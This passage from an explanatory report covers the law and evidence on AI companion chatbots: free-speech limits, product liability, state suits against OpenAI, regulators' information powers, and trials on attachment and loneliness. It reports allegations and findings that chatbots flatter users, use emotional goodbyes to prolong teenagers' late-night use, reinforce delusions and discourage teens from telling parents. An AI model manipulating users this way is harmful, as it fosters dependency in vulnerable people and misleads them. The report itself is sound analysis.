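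**New York's flattery ban** is more vulnerable. An official must read a reply to decide whether it flatters, and that is a common sign that a rule depends on content. If the reply is protected speech, courts would probably apply strict scrutiny. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the studies did not show that the games caused harm. New York would need similar evidence that flattery causes harm. The goodbye experiments would help little because they tested other tactics on adults.

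New York's best defence is that the state is regulating a commercial product that deceives children to keep them using it. That defence works much better for the ban on claiming to be human than for the ban on presenting personal opinions. California's rules on praise and romantic interest face a similar problem, although the "reasonable measures" requirement lightens the burden.

Age checks raise a separate issue because they affect adults. In 2025, the Supreme Court upheld, under intermediate scrutiny, a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify users' ages. But that law concerned sexual material that states may keep from minors. Outside that category, some courts have applied strict scrutiny and struck down limits on children's access to online platforms. The GUARD Act would be especially vulnerable to a constitutional challenge because it would block children from harmless conversations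 with AI companions as well as dangerous ones.

### How product liability reaches engagement features

An injured user can sue under existing law. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases typically combine claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligence, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Some add claims for wrongful death, emotional distress or unjust enrichment.

State laws vary, but a plaintiff bringing a design claim must usually show that the app counts as a product, that its design was unreasonably dangerous, that the design caused an injury, and that the injury deserves compensation. To prove that the design was unreasonably dangerous, plaintiffs often point to a safer design that the company could have used at reasonable cost.

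Suppose the student who deletes the example app before her exams sues over two months of insomnia. Her lawyers could argue that the emotional goodbye messages were the defect and that a neutral goodbye was the safer alternative. An internal test showing that neutral goodbyes shortened late-night sessions would help prove that the messages kept users awake.

The first of companies' two main defences is the First Amendment. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway allowed product liability claims to the extent that they arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app, but a companion's declaration of love could count as either a defect or an expression.

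The other defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. This defence fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model generates the replies. Character.AI might argue that its users create the characters, but those users do not write the characters' messages.

Product liability can protect adults as well as children, and it can apply to harmful features that no legislature thought to ban. But it usually applies only after someone is hurt, and it gives careful companies little advance guidance on how much warmth in a chatbot would make them liable.

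### What the lawsuits have produced

Juries have held social media companies liable for engagement-driven design. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. It awarded her $6 million in total. Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay rather than the posts she saw. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

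In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended another trial over teen addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Meta also agreed to add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The settlement binds only Meta and sets no legal precedent, but it gives other companies a strong financial reason to examine their own designs.

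Lawsuits over AI companions have so far produced less case law. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Settling is not an admission of liability, and the families' allegations remain untested. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI the same month, alleging that it failed to protect minors.

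### The eight states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable and engaging, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

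These are consumer protection cases. A state can argue that OpenAI misled the public about safety or treated consumers unfairly, and it generally does not have to prove that a specific design feature caused a particular person's death. Such claims therefore suit harm spread across many users. The states must still show that the company's statements were deceptive or its practices unfair, and making a chatbot pleasant to use is not in itself deceptive or unfair.

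OpenAI responds that it has built protections for teenagers, including parental controls and break reminders. It says that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use it do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. These figures are relevant but do not settle the allegations, because a low average can hide a small group of very heavy users, and a teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also confide in it.

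OpenAI also wants rules that cover the entire industry, "not just one company". This is a reasonable argument against making policy through lawsuits, because a court order against OpenAI would not bind Replika.

The coalition is much smaller than the group of 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, and seven of its eight members are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). But OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits, a case Florida filed in June and another the Canadian province of British Columbia filed in September. If any of these cases reaches the stage where the parties exchange evidence, OpenAI may have to hand over internal records on how it trained ChatGPT and what it knew about heavy users.

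## Obtaining evidence about engagement from a company

Anyone can count a companion's notifications from outside, but usually only the company knows how it trained the model, what its A/B tests found and how late its teenage users stay up. Authorities in the EU, the US and elsewhere can demand some of this information. Suppose one of them suspects that the example app's goodbye message costs teenagers sleep. It might have any of three powers:

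- **Asking for existing data.** The company must hand over what it has, such as an A/B test of different goodbye messages. If it never ran one, the authority gets nothing.
- **Requiring new tests.** The company must find out something it doesn't yet know, for instance by giving some users a neutral goodbye and measuring their late-night use.
- **Making the company prove its case.** The company must show that the message is lawful or safe, and it loses if its evidence is missing or weak.

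Most legal powers over AI companions let authorities obtain only data that already exists. Neither the EU nor any US state currently requires companies to prove before launch that an ordinary companion does not cause dependency.

| Law and who uses it | Companies covered | Trigger | What it can produce | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: market surveillance authorities or the AI Office | Any provider of a companion in the EU | The authority's own initiative or a complaint | Existing data | Authorities must protect trade secrets |
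| Digital Services Act (DSA): European Commission | Very large platforms and search engines | Routine supervision or a suspected breach | Existing data, plus yearly risk assessments and audits | Companies publish the reports but may remove confidential parts |
| DSA: approved researchers | The same | A project on systemic risks in the EU | Existing data | Researchers must secure the data and publish their results |
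| GDPR: data protection authorities | Any company handling personal data under the GDPR | The authority's own initiative or a complaint | Existing data, and proof that the company uses personal data lawfully | Officials have a duty of secrecy |
| FTC Act, section 6(b): Federal Trade Commission | Companies the FTC selects | A vote of the commissioners | Existing data | The FTC reports confidential business data in aggregate or anonymous form |
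| California SB 1119: risk assessment | Operators that allow children | A launch or substantial change, from July 2027 | A new assessment | No duty to publish it |
| California SB 1119: independent audit | The same, but until 2032 only those with revenue of at least $500 million | Every two years, with the first due by 2029 for existing chatbots | A check on compliance with the law | Summaries for the attorney general and the public; the full report is confidential |
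| Australia's Online Safety Act: eSafety Commissioner | Online services available in Australia | A notice from the regulator | Existing data | The regulator may publish summaries |
| China's 2025 draft rules: cyberspace authorities | Human-like AI services offered to the public | A launch, a major change or a set number of users | A new assessment that covers time spent | The company files its report with the regulator |

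### What an EU market surveillance authority can demand

Article 74 of the AI Act gives authorities the powers in Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products. Legislators wrote that regulation largely with physical goods in mind, but the AI Act extends it to every AI system it covers, including companions. An authority can:

- demand documents, technical specifications, data and other information about compliance, in any format;
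- obtain access to embedded software if it needs this to assess compliance;
- inspect a company's premises without warning;
- acquire the product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it.

The request must concern compliance with the law. An internal comparison of goodbye messages would easily qualify, because it bears on whether the app manipulates people and whether harm is likely. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small or medium-sized company, the limit is the lower of the two.

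For high-risk systems, Article 74 also gives authorities full access to the documentation and the training and testing data sets. An authority can obtain the source code if other methods are not enough. The provider of a high-risk system must prepare a technical file before launch, keep it for ten years and monitor the product after selling it. Once those duties apply, the provider will have to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

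An ordinary companion is not high-risk, so its provider has no duty to keep such a file. An authority can demand whatever exists, but a company that never studied late-night use can truthfully answer that it has no study. The authority could then ask for the usage logs and analyse them itself, but it would learn only when people used the app, not whether they had wanted to stop.

Regulation 2019/1020 does not expressly let an authority order an experiment on users. The authority can test the app itself, for example by posing as a 15-year-old and saying goodbye 200 times. Such a test would show what the app writes to a teenager, but not how the messages affect real teenagers. The authority can order the company to correct the product only after establishing a breach.

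### Documentation of the underlying model

The large language model behind a companion may have technical documentation even though the companion does not. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and give the documentation to the AI Office on request, with an exception for some open-source models. The documentation must cover training methods, key design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for".

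That is very close to what a reviewer of engagement-driven design needs to know. A file on Meta's model, for instance, might show whether heart reactions were part of the training reward and how much weight they had.

The file is less useful for a small companion that adapts someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Tuning a companion on users' reactions would rarely use that much. The documentation would then describe the original model and omit the training most likely to have made the companion clingy.

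### The AI Office's wider role

The AI Office takes the place of the national authorities for the systems it supervises, and it can demand the same kinds of information as they can. Since the July 2026 amendment, those systems have included companions built into very large platforms, such as My AI in Snapchat.

This division of work makes sense for the largest services, since a single office can build expertise and doesn't have to coordinate 27 investigations. But it leaves specialised companions that run on another company's model to national authorities, some of which may have few people who can interpret a reward model.

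The amendment changed who investigates but did not require companies to measure dependency. If OpenAI had never tested whether a feature made people dependent, there would be no test result for the AI Office to obtain.

### Information requests, audits and researchers under the DSA

The Commission has stronger powers over services that the DSA classes as very large. It can demand information, inspect premises, question staff, and order a company to open its databases and explain its algorithms. It can fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover for a misleading answer.

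These services' yearly risk assessments and audits also produce evidence without the Commission requesting it. The companies must keep the supporting documents for each risk assessment for at least three years and give them to the Commission if it asks.

The yearly assessment is the closest EU law comes to requiring new tests of engagement features. A company can hardly assess whether a feature encourages addiction without some evidence. But the DSA does not prescribe a method, so a company might review published research even when an experiment on its own product would be far more informative. The auditor can criticise that choice, but the company selects and pays the auditor, although the DSA sets rules on independence.

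Researchers can also obtain data that a very large service has not published. The procedure under Article 40 has four steps:

1. A researcher at a research organisation applies to a national Digital Services Coordinator, the authority that supervises the DSA in an EU country.
2. The coordinator checks that the project concerns systemic risks in the EU, that it needs the data, and that the researcher is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure.
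3. The coordinator sends the request to the company. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it lacks the data or because sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets.
4. The researcher studies the data and publishes the results free of charge.

The detailed rules for researchers' access to data have applied since October 2025, and the Commission gives A/B test results as an example of what researchers can request. A psychologist could therefore ask for the results of a company's earlier comparison of two notification schedules, but could not make the company run a new one.

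ChatGPT comes under these duties in January 2027, so its first audit will probably not become public until 2028. Whether researchers can ask about ordinary chat depends on whether chat counts as part of the designated search engine, and that is not yet settled.

None of these special powers applies to a companion with only private chats. Character.AI is a platform below the size threshold, so it may have to answer a national coordinator's questions about a suspected breach of its duties to minors, but it does not have to give researchers access to its data.

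### Where EU law makes the company prove something

Three other EU laws put part of the burden of proof on the company, and they apply to small companies too.

**The GDPR** requires a company to be able to show that it handles personal data lawfully. A data protection authority can demand any information it needs, carry out an audit and inspect the data. If a use of data is likely to pose a high risk to people, the company must also assess that risk beforehand.

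A user of the example app has her own right under the GDPR to ask for a copy of her personal data. The copy would normally include her conversations and may include what the company has inferred about her. She is unlikely to get other people's data or the results of a test on 10,000 users this way.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lets a court or authority require evidence for a factual claim in marketing, where appropriate in the circumstances. If the evidence is missing or inadequate, it can treat the claim as inaccurate. A company that advertises a companion as "proven to reduce loneliness" could therefore have to produce the proof. It can avoid this by advertising only "a friend who's always there", which is much harder to test.

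**The new Product Liability Directive** applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software and allows compensation for medically recognised damage to psychological health. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this.

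This directive could matter a great deal for AI companions because a user would not have to wait for a regulator to act. She would still need a recognised injury, and wanting to spend less time with the app would not be enough.

### The FTC's questions to seven companies

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission voted 3–0 to demand reports on companion chatbots from Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which authorises wide-ranging studies without a specific law enforcement purpose (FTC, 2025). Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, is the only specialised companion company on the list, which does not include Replika, Nomi or Chai.

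The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gives a reviewer a good model for questions about engagement. Among other things, each company had to provide:

- how it makes money from its companions, and any link it has drawn between revenue and measures of use;
- its plans to make chats longer or more frequent, and the features likely to have that effect;
- the number of daily sessions and the minutes of use, by month and age group;
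- any research connecting the product with harm or with longer use, including A/B tests;
- the safety measures it considered, which ones it rejected and why;
- complaints from users and concerns raised by its own staff.

The order's definition of "negative impact" includes "extended or excessive use", so a company cannot leave out a study of compulsive use by arguing that nobody was injured.

The FTC also asked for medians and for the 75th and 95th percentiles, which are much more informative than averages. If 90 out of 100 teenagers use a chatbot for 5 minutes a day and the other 10 use it for 100 minutes, the average is 14.5 minutes, which sounds harmless. The median is 5 minutes, and the 95th percentile is 100. OpenAI's average of under 15 minutes a day for teenagers could come from this pattern or from one in which almost all of them use ChatGPT for about 15 minutes. The percentiles would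 distinguish between the two.

The order covers only information that the company has or controls. The company may have to calculate new percentiles from its logs, but it does not have to survey users or run an experiment. If it cannot answer a question fully, it must give what it has and explain the gap. A company official must swear to the answers, which makes careless or false ones riskier.

The FTC will publish confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form. Its eventual report may therefore describe heavy use across the industry without identifying which company has the most late-night use by teenagers. The FTC must normally give a company ten days' notice before disclosing a submission the company marked as confidential.

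### What has come of the orders

Companies had 45 days to respond, and *US FTC gets responses to chatbot survey as it prioritizes kids' privacy* (Hughes, 2025) reported that the first answers were arriving by November 2025. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. In June, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that he expected to release the report "sometime next year". He said such studies usually take about five years, and that the agency had chosen only a few companies so that it could report before the industry changed beyond recognition.

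Ferguson hopes the report will help Congress and state legislators, whose debates have relied heavily on anecdotes and prominent cases. He also told MLex he wanted to understand the market before bringing enforcement actions. That order is reasonable, but its drawback is that California and New York wrote their 2026 laws without the data, and those laws will be in force before legislators can read the report.

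The FTC can demand documents for an investigation as well as a study. In October 2026, it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The subpoenas reportedly concern safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. They are part of an inquiry that began in summer 2026 and is separate from the companion study.

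State attorneys general can generally subpoena records too when they suspect a breach of consumer protection law. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. But a court may keep them sealed, and the case may settle before anyone outside it has read them.

### California's risk assessment before launch

From July 2027, if an operator allows children to use a companion, SB 1119 will require the operator to assess the companion's risks before making it available in California. The operator must repeat the assessment before releasing a version that materially changes how the companion works or performs. Retraining the example app's model on users' reactions could well count as such a change if the new version behaved noticeably differently.

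The assessment must summarise the operator's evaluations of each "covered harm" and describe its methods. An operator that used only publicly available benchmarks must explain why it ran no other evaluations. It must also take reasonable measures against the risks it finds, and document them. The bill text on GovBuddy lists four covered harms:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
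- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child";
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy;
- unlawful discrimination.

Dependency is not a listed harm, so an operator would have to consider it only if it could foreseeably lead to one, such as severe psychological harm. A girl who wants to use the app less and can't, but still sleeps and does her schoolwork, might fall outside the assessment. The reference to a reasonable child could also narrow the assessment, since an operator might argue that only an unusually vulnerable child would react badly.

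This power can still require an operator to do new work, because the operator cannot comply by saying that it never looked for harm. But the operator chooses the methods, which weakens the requirement. A team could ask a model 1,000 questions about self-harm and record only safe answers, without learning how six months of friendly conversation affects a 14-year-old.

California does require operators to test their controls on representative samples of children and parents, by January 2028 and every two years after that. The tests are meant to ensure that people can find and use the safety features. A company could recruit the same families to study whether children struggle to stop using the app, but the law does not require it to.

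### California's independent audits

An outside auditor must check any companion that was available by 1 January 2029 and must check newer companions before their release. Audits then follow every two years. An operator also needs an audit before releasing a substantial change if its own assessment shows that the change increases the risk to children.

Operators with gross revenue below $500 million in the previous year are exempt from the audit, though not the risk assessment, until 2032. Meta is far above the threshold, but the exemption probably covers nearly every specialised companion company. There is a case for sparing start-ups an expensive audit, but small companies are also less likely to have safety staff. For several years, the audits will therefore miss many of the products that most need an outside check.

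The auditor examines whether the operator has adopted and followed policies that comply with the act. For example, the auditor could check that sessions stop after an hour, that notifications are off and that the operator has tested its anti-flattery measures. The auditor has no separate duty to find out whether children depend on the companion, so an operator that followed the rules could pass even if it had heavy users who badly want to cut down.

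Auditors can see all the documents they reasonably need, but the operator may make them read on its premises and restrict note-taking. After the audit, three versions of the findings go to different readers:

- The attorney general receives a summary within 30 business days.
- The public gets a high-level summary on the operator's website within 90 days.
- The attorney general can obtain the full report "for cause". The operator may redact trade secrets and private information, and the report stays confidential, though the attorney general can use it in enforcement.

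Under an earlier version of SB 1119, the attorney general would have written standards for auditors and set up a process for qualified researchers, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. Neither provision is in the final act, so California has no equivalent of the DSA's access for researchers. The final act contains two versions of the audit section, and which one takes effect depends on AB 1405, a separate bill on auditing. The dates, the exemption and the confidentiality rules are the same in both.

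SB 243's annual reports will not provide the missing evidence about engagement. From July 2027, operators must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they have for dealing with suicidal thoughts. They do not have to report minutes of use, number of sessions or signs of dependency.

### Australia's notices to four companion companies

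Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has questioned smaller companies that the FTC did not include. On 16 October 2025, it sent one-off notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* explains that the Online Safety Act also allows periodic notices. Companies that did not comply risked penalties of up to A$825,000 a day, according to Digital Watch's *Australia demands answers from AI chatbot providers over child safety*.

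eSafety published the results in March 2026, five months after sending the notices. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* (2026) focuses on child sexual abuse material, self-harm, pornography and age checks. It reports whether the apps tell users how long they have spent with a companion, but gives no figures for minutes or sessions and does not address dependence.

In their answers, Character.AI, Nomi and Chai all said that they used individual and collective chat histories to fine-tune their models. The published findings do not specify which user reactions the training rewarded, so they cannot show whether the companies were training for longer use. That would be an obvious question for a second notice.

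The answers also show that what a regulator can learn by asking depends on the records a company keeps. Nomi, which had seven staff and nobody dedicated to safety, said it no longer recorded the error rates of some of its safety tools. Chub AI had no error rates for any of its tools. eSafety did not test the companies' claims, and it withheld some sensitive information from publication.

Several products changed after the notices. According to eSafety, Chub AI withdrew from Australia, Chai stopped offering free chats there and Character.AI ended chat for Australian users under 18. The regulator considers these changes positive. The notices were not the only cause, because new Australian rules on age-restricted material took effect in March 2026 and Character.AI had announced its ban on under-18s in October 2025. Still, Chub AI's decision shows that a company may leave a small market rather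 than meet its regulator's expectations.

### China's draft duty to assess dependence

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for human-like interactive AI services in December 2025. They address dependence more directly than any EU or US law. Providers would have to be able to recognise a user's state, assess the user's emotions and dependence on the service, and intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. The draft would also prohibit providers from designing services to addict users or replace social contact.

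Providers would have to carry out a security assessment when they launched a service, changed it substantially, or reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment would cover users' ages, how long they use the service, how the provider identifies high-risk users and how it handles complaints. The provider would send its report to the provincial cyberspace authority.

The draft therefore combines new tests with a duty to report to the state. It does not establish how to measure dependence, so a company might label everyone who chats for more than two hours a day as dependent. It also creates a serious privacy problem, because providers have to analyse intimate conversations to judge a user's emotional state. A lonely user might reasonably not want the company to keep a dependence score, particularly where the authorities can demand its data.

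These terms come from the consultation draft, and only the final measures bind companies. A provider in China should check whether the final measures include the duty to assess dependence, and in what form.

### What authorities could demand of the example app today

In early December 2026, several authorities could demand the example app's existing records, but few could make the company create new ones.

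| Who might ask | What the company would have to provide |
|---|---|
| An EU market surveillance authority | Tests of the goodbye message, usage logs, training records and other existing data relevant to Article 5 or Article 50 |
| An EU data protection authority | Its legal basis for using conversations in notifications or training, with proof, and a prior risk assessment if the use is high-risk |
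| An EU consumer authority | Evidence for factual claims in its advertising |
| A user in the EU | That user's own personal data |
| The FTC | Answers to a similar order or a subpoena, if the FTC chose to send one |
| The attorneys general of California and New York | Records relevant to a suspected breach of state law |

The company does not yet have to prepare California's risk assessment, a requirement that starts in July 2027. If its revenue stays below $500 million, it will not need a child safety audit before 2032. It does not have to write a yearly DSA assessment or give researchers access. Australia's regulator has no reason to send it a notice unless it offers the app in Australia.

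Suppose a company compared an emotional goodbye message with a neutral one and found that the emotional version kept teenagers chatting after midnight. An EU authority could demand that result, and it would be strong evidence. A competitor that sent the same message without testing it would have no comparable evidence to provide. Laws that only let authorities demand existing data can therefore reward companies for not testing. The remedy is to require the test, as California partly does for children, or to hold the missing evidence against the company, as EU consumer law does for advertising claims.

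## What studies have found about companion use and dependency

The best evidence on how companions affect people comes from randomised trials, which assign participants to chatbots by chance. These trials show that a warmer, more personal chatbot makes adults more attached to it within a month, but they give much weaker evidence that companions make the average user lonelier.

Studies using surveys and usage logs often follow people for longer and regularly link heavy use with loneliness and dependency. But this link does not show that companions cause loneliness, because lonely people may use them more.

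### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The results cover the 981 people who finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

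The assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. But people who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Those who trusted the chatbot more or felt more drawn to it tended to report more dependence.

An accompanying paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), presents the voice results differently. It reports that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users after controlling for time spent, which means comparing people who used ChatGPT for similar lengths of time. But voice itself may change how long people talk, so voice and text users with equal minutes may not be comparable. The finding of no significant effect is safer to rely on, although each voice or text group had only about 330 people and the trial could have missed a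 small difference.

On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the four weeks but also socialised less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 61% did not complete the study, and they may have differed from those who did.

### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial based on a distinction psychologists use to explain addiction. *Liking* is the pleasure people get from an activity, and *wanting* is the drive to continue it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may want to play more while enjoying it less.

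The researchers made five versions of a Llama model, ranging from cold and formal to very sociable. They varied the model's warmth with a steering vector, a pattern added to its internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction. The sociable, "relationship-seeking" versions joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have life experiences and expressed a personal interest in the user.

A representative sample of 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version of the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. Random assignment also determined whether each person discussed emotional topics or politics, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations.

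The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Average difference for warm versions | How it changed over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points | The advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | Stable |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for warm ones |
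| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for warm ones |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

Wanting and liking diverged, but the changes were modest. Participants' ratings of how engaging they found the warm versions fell by only about 3 points over 20 sessions. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so part of the rise may be ordinary regret at the end of a routine.

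The trial also tested behaviour by letting participants spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The moderately warm version drew the most goodbyes, but the warm versions as a group did not draw significantly more than the cold ones.

Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as showing signals of dependency, because their sadness at parting rose while their enjoyment fell. This does not mean that 23% were dependent. The group includes people who used the cold versions, and ordinary ups and downs in the ratings would put some people in it by chance. The ratings also do not show whether anyone found it hard to cut down.

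The comparison between versions is more informative. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who used a warm version than among those who used a cold one, or one additional person in every 23. When people discussed emotional topics with a warm version, the difference was about 9 points, or one in 11.

Using a warm chatbot for four weeks made no measurable difference to people's emotional or social health. The results make an average effect on emotional health larger than about a twentieth of a standard deviation unlikely in either direction. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm version, but this effect faded over the month.

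Participants who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they did about as well as a separate group who had used the chatbot only once, so they may have missed out on a benefit rather than been harmed, although the separate group was not randomly assigned.

People became most attached to the moderately warm version, while the warmest one put them off. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that moderate level of warmth. Companies usually train models on reactions to single conversations, where warm versions have their biggest advantage, so they may overestimate how much users will like the result a month later.

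Participants clearly noticed when the chatbot remembered them and saw it as slightly more of a friend, but they did not find it more engaging. California and New York both restrict memory for children, but this trial provides little evidence that memory is a main cause of attachment. Four weeks of short chats is a weak test, though, because a companion that remembers two years of conversations has far more to draw on.

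### Companions compared with other activities

Other trials compared using a chatbot with doing something else. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared using Replika with playing word games. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which students texted either a chatbot or another student. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) examined what happens when people stop using AI.

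In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied AI flattery in a set of experiments with 3,075 people. The longest experiment lasted three weeks.

| Trial | Participants and length | What participants did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, 21 days | Used Replika or played word games for at least 10 minutes a day | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
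| UBC Psychology | 296 first-semester students, two weeks | Texted a fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence in a journal each day | Only texting a student reduced loneliness |
| *AI Deactivation* | 625 ChatGPT users, two weeks | Gave up AI for 14 days or for one day | Slightly less loneliness (a coefficient of −0.10) and more contact in person after 14 days |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A representative US sample, three weeks | Talked to a flattering AI | Lower satisfaction with real-world social interactions |

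The Replika trial is evidence against the idea that everyone who tries a companion gets hooked. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that in a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. But only 155 people finished the trial, too few to detect a small effect. The researchers had also asked them not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which may have kept the relationship shallow.

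People who wanted more social contact tended to see Replika as more human-like. Those who saw it that way said it had a bigger, generally more positive effect on their relationships. Their scores on a separate scale of social health showed no such pattern, so it is unclear whether their relationships had improved.

In the student trial, the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners. It also left students in a better mood than the journal did, yet they were no less lonely two weeks later. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. Elizabeth Dunn, its senior author, points out that students have many chances to meet people and that companions might do more for isolated older adults.

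Participants in the deactivation trial used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, so the result is weak evidence about AI companions. Some may have felt less lonely because they asked a colleague for help instead of ChatGPT.

The flattery experiments are the most relevant to New York's ban on flattering minors. After three weeks, participants were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the flattering AI as from close friends and family. Offered a choice of styles, most preferred flattery because it made them feel understood, not because the advice was better. These results would help New York defend the ban in court but would not settle the matter, because lower satisfaction is a fairly mild harm and the effect on children could be different.

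*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) also found a shift in preferences. After 28 days of conversations with ChatGPT, participants made different choices about whom to approach with personal issues, even when they had not chosen to discuss them with an AI. The study's design closely matches that of the MIT and OpenAI trial, and the two papers may describe the same participants, so a reviewer should not count them as independent evidence.

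### Does companion use cause loneliness?

Suppose a man's partner leaves him in March, and by April he is talking to an AI companion for two hours every night. A survey in April would show him as lonely and a heavy user, whether the companion was making him lonelier, helping him or having no effect.

This problem, called reverse causation when the supposed effect is the cause, affects most studies of heavy use and part of the MIT and OpenAI trial. Researchers assigned the voices at random, but participants chose how many extra minutes to spend, and the lonelier ones may have spent more.

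Following people over time helps because researchers can see which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year, surveying them four times. The answer depended on how they measured loneliness:

- **A single question about emotional isolation.** People who increased their use of social chatbots later felt more isolated.
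- **A broader measure of social connection.** People who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

The results suggest that loneliness and chatbot use may each influence the other. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and advise against drawing strong conclusions. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn sounds more confident that loneliness leads people to chatbots.

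In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to be heavier users a year later, and the heavier users at that point had lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the link between heavier use and lower well-being.

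The effects were tiny. Initial use one standard deviation above average predicted well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower through continued use, and had no significant direct link with later well-being. The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same survey, so they cannot tell whether chatting replaced time with friends or filled time people already spent alone. Nearly two-thirds of the original sample did not take part in the second survey.

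Effects may be larger among isolated people than on average. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who turn to companions for emotional support. This association doesn't establish that companions worsen loneliness, as the headline suggests they may, because people who already had lower well-being may have been more likely to seek that support.

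The randomized trials therefore support the claims that a warmer chatbot increases attachment and that flattery makes other people's company less satisfying. The claim that long hours with a companion cause loneliness or dependency still rests on correlation, because none of these trials randomly assigned people to heavy companion use. The deactivation trial comes closest, but its participants were mostly not using ChatGPT for company.

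### How concentrated emotional use is

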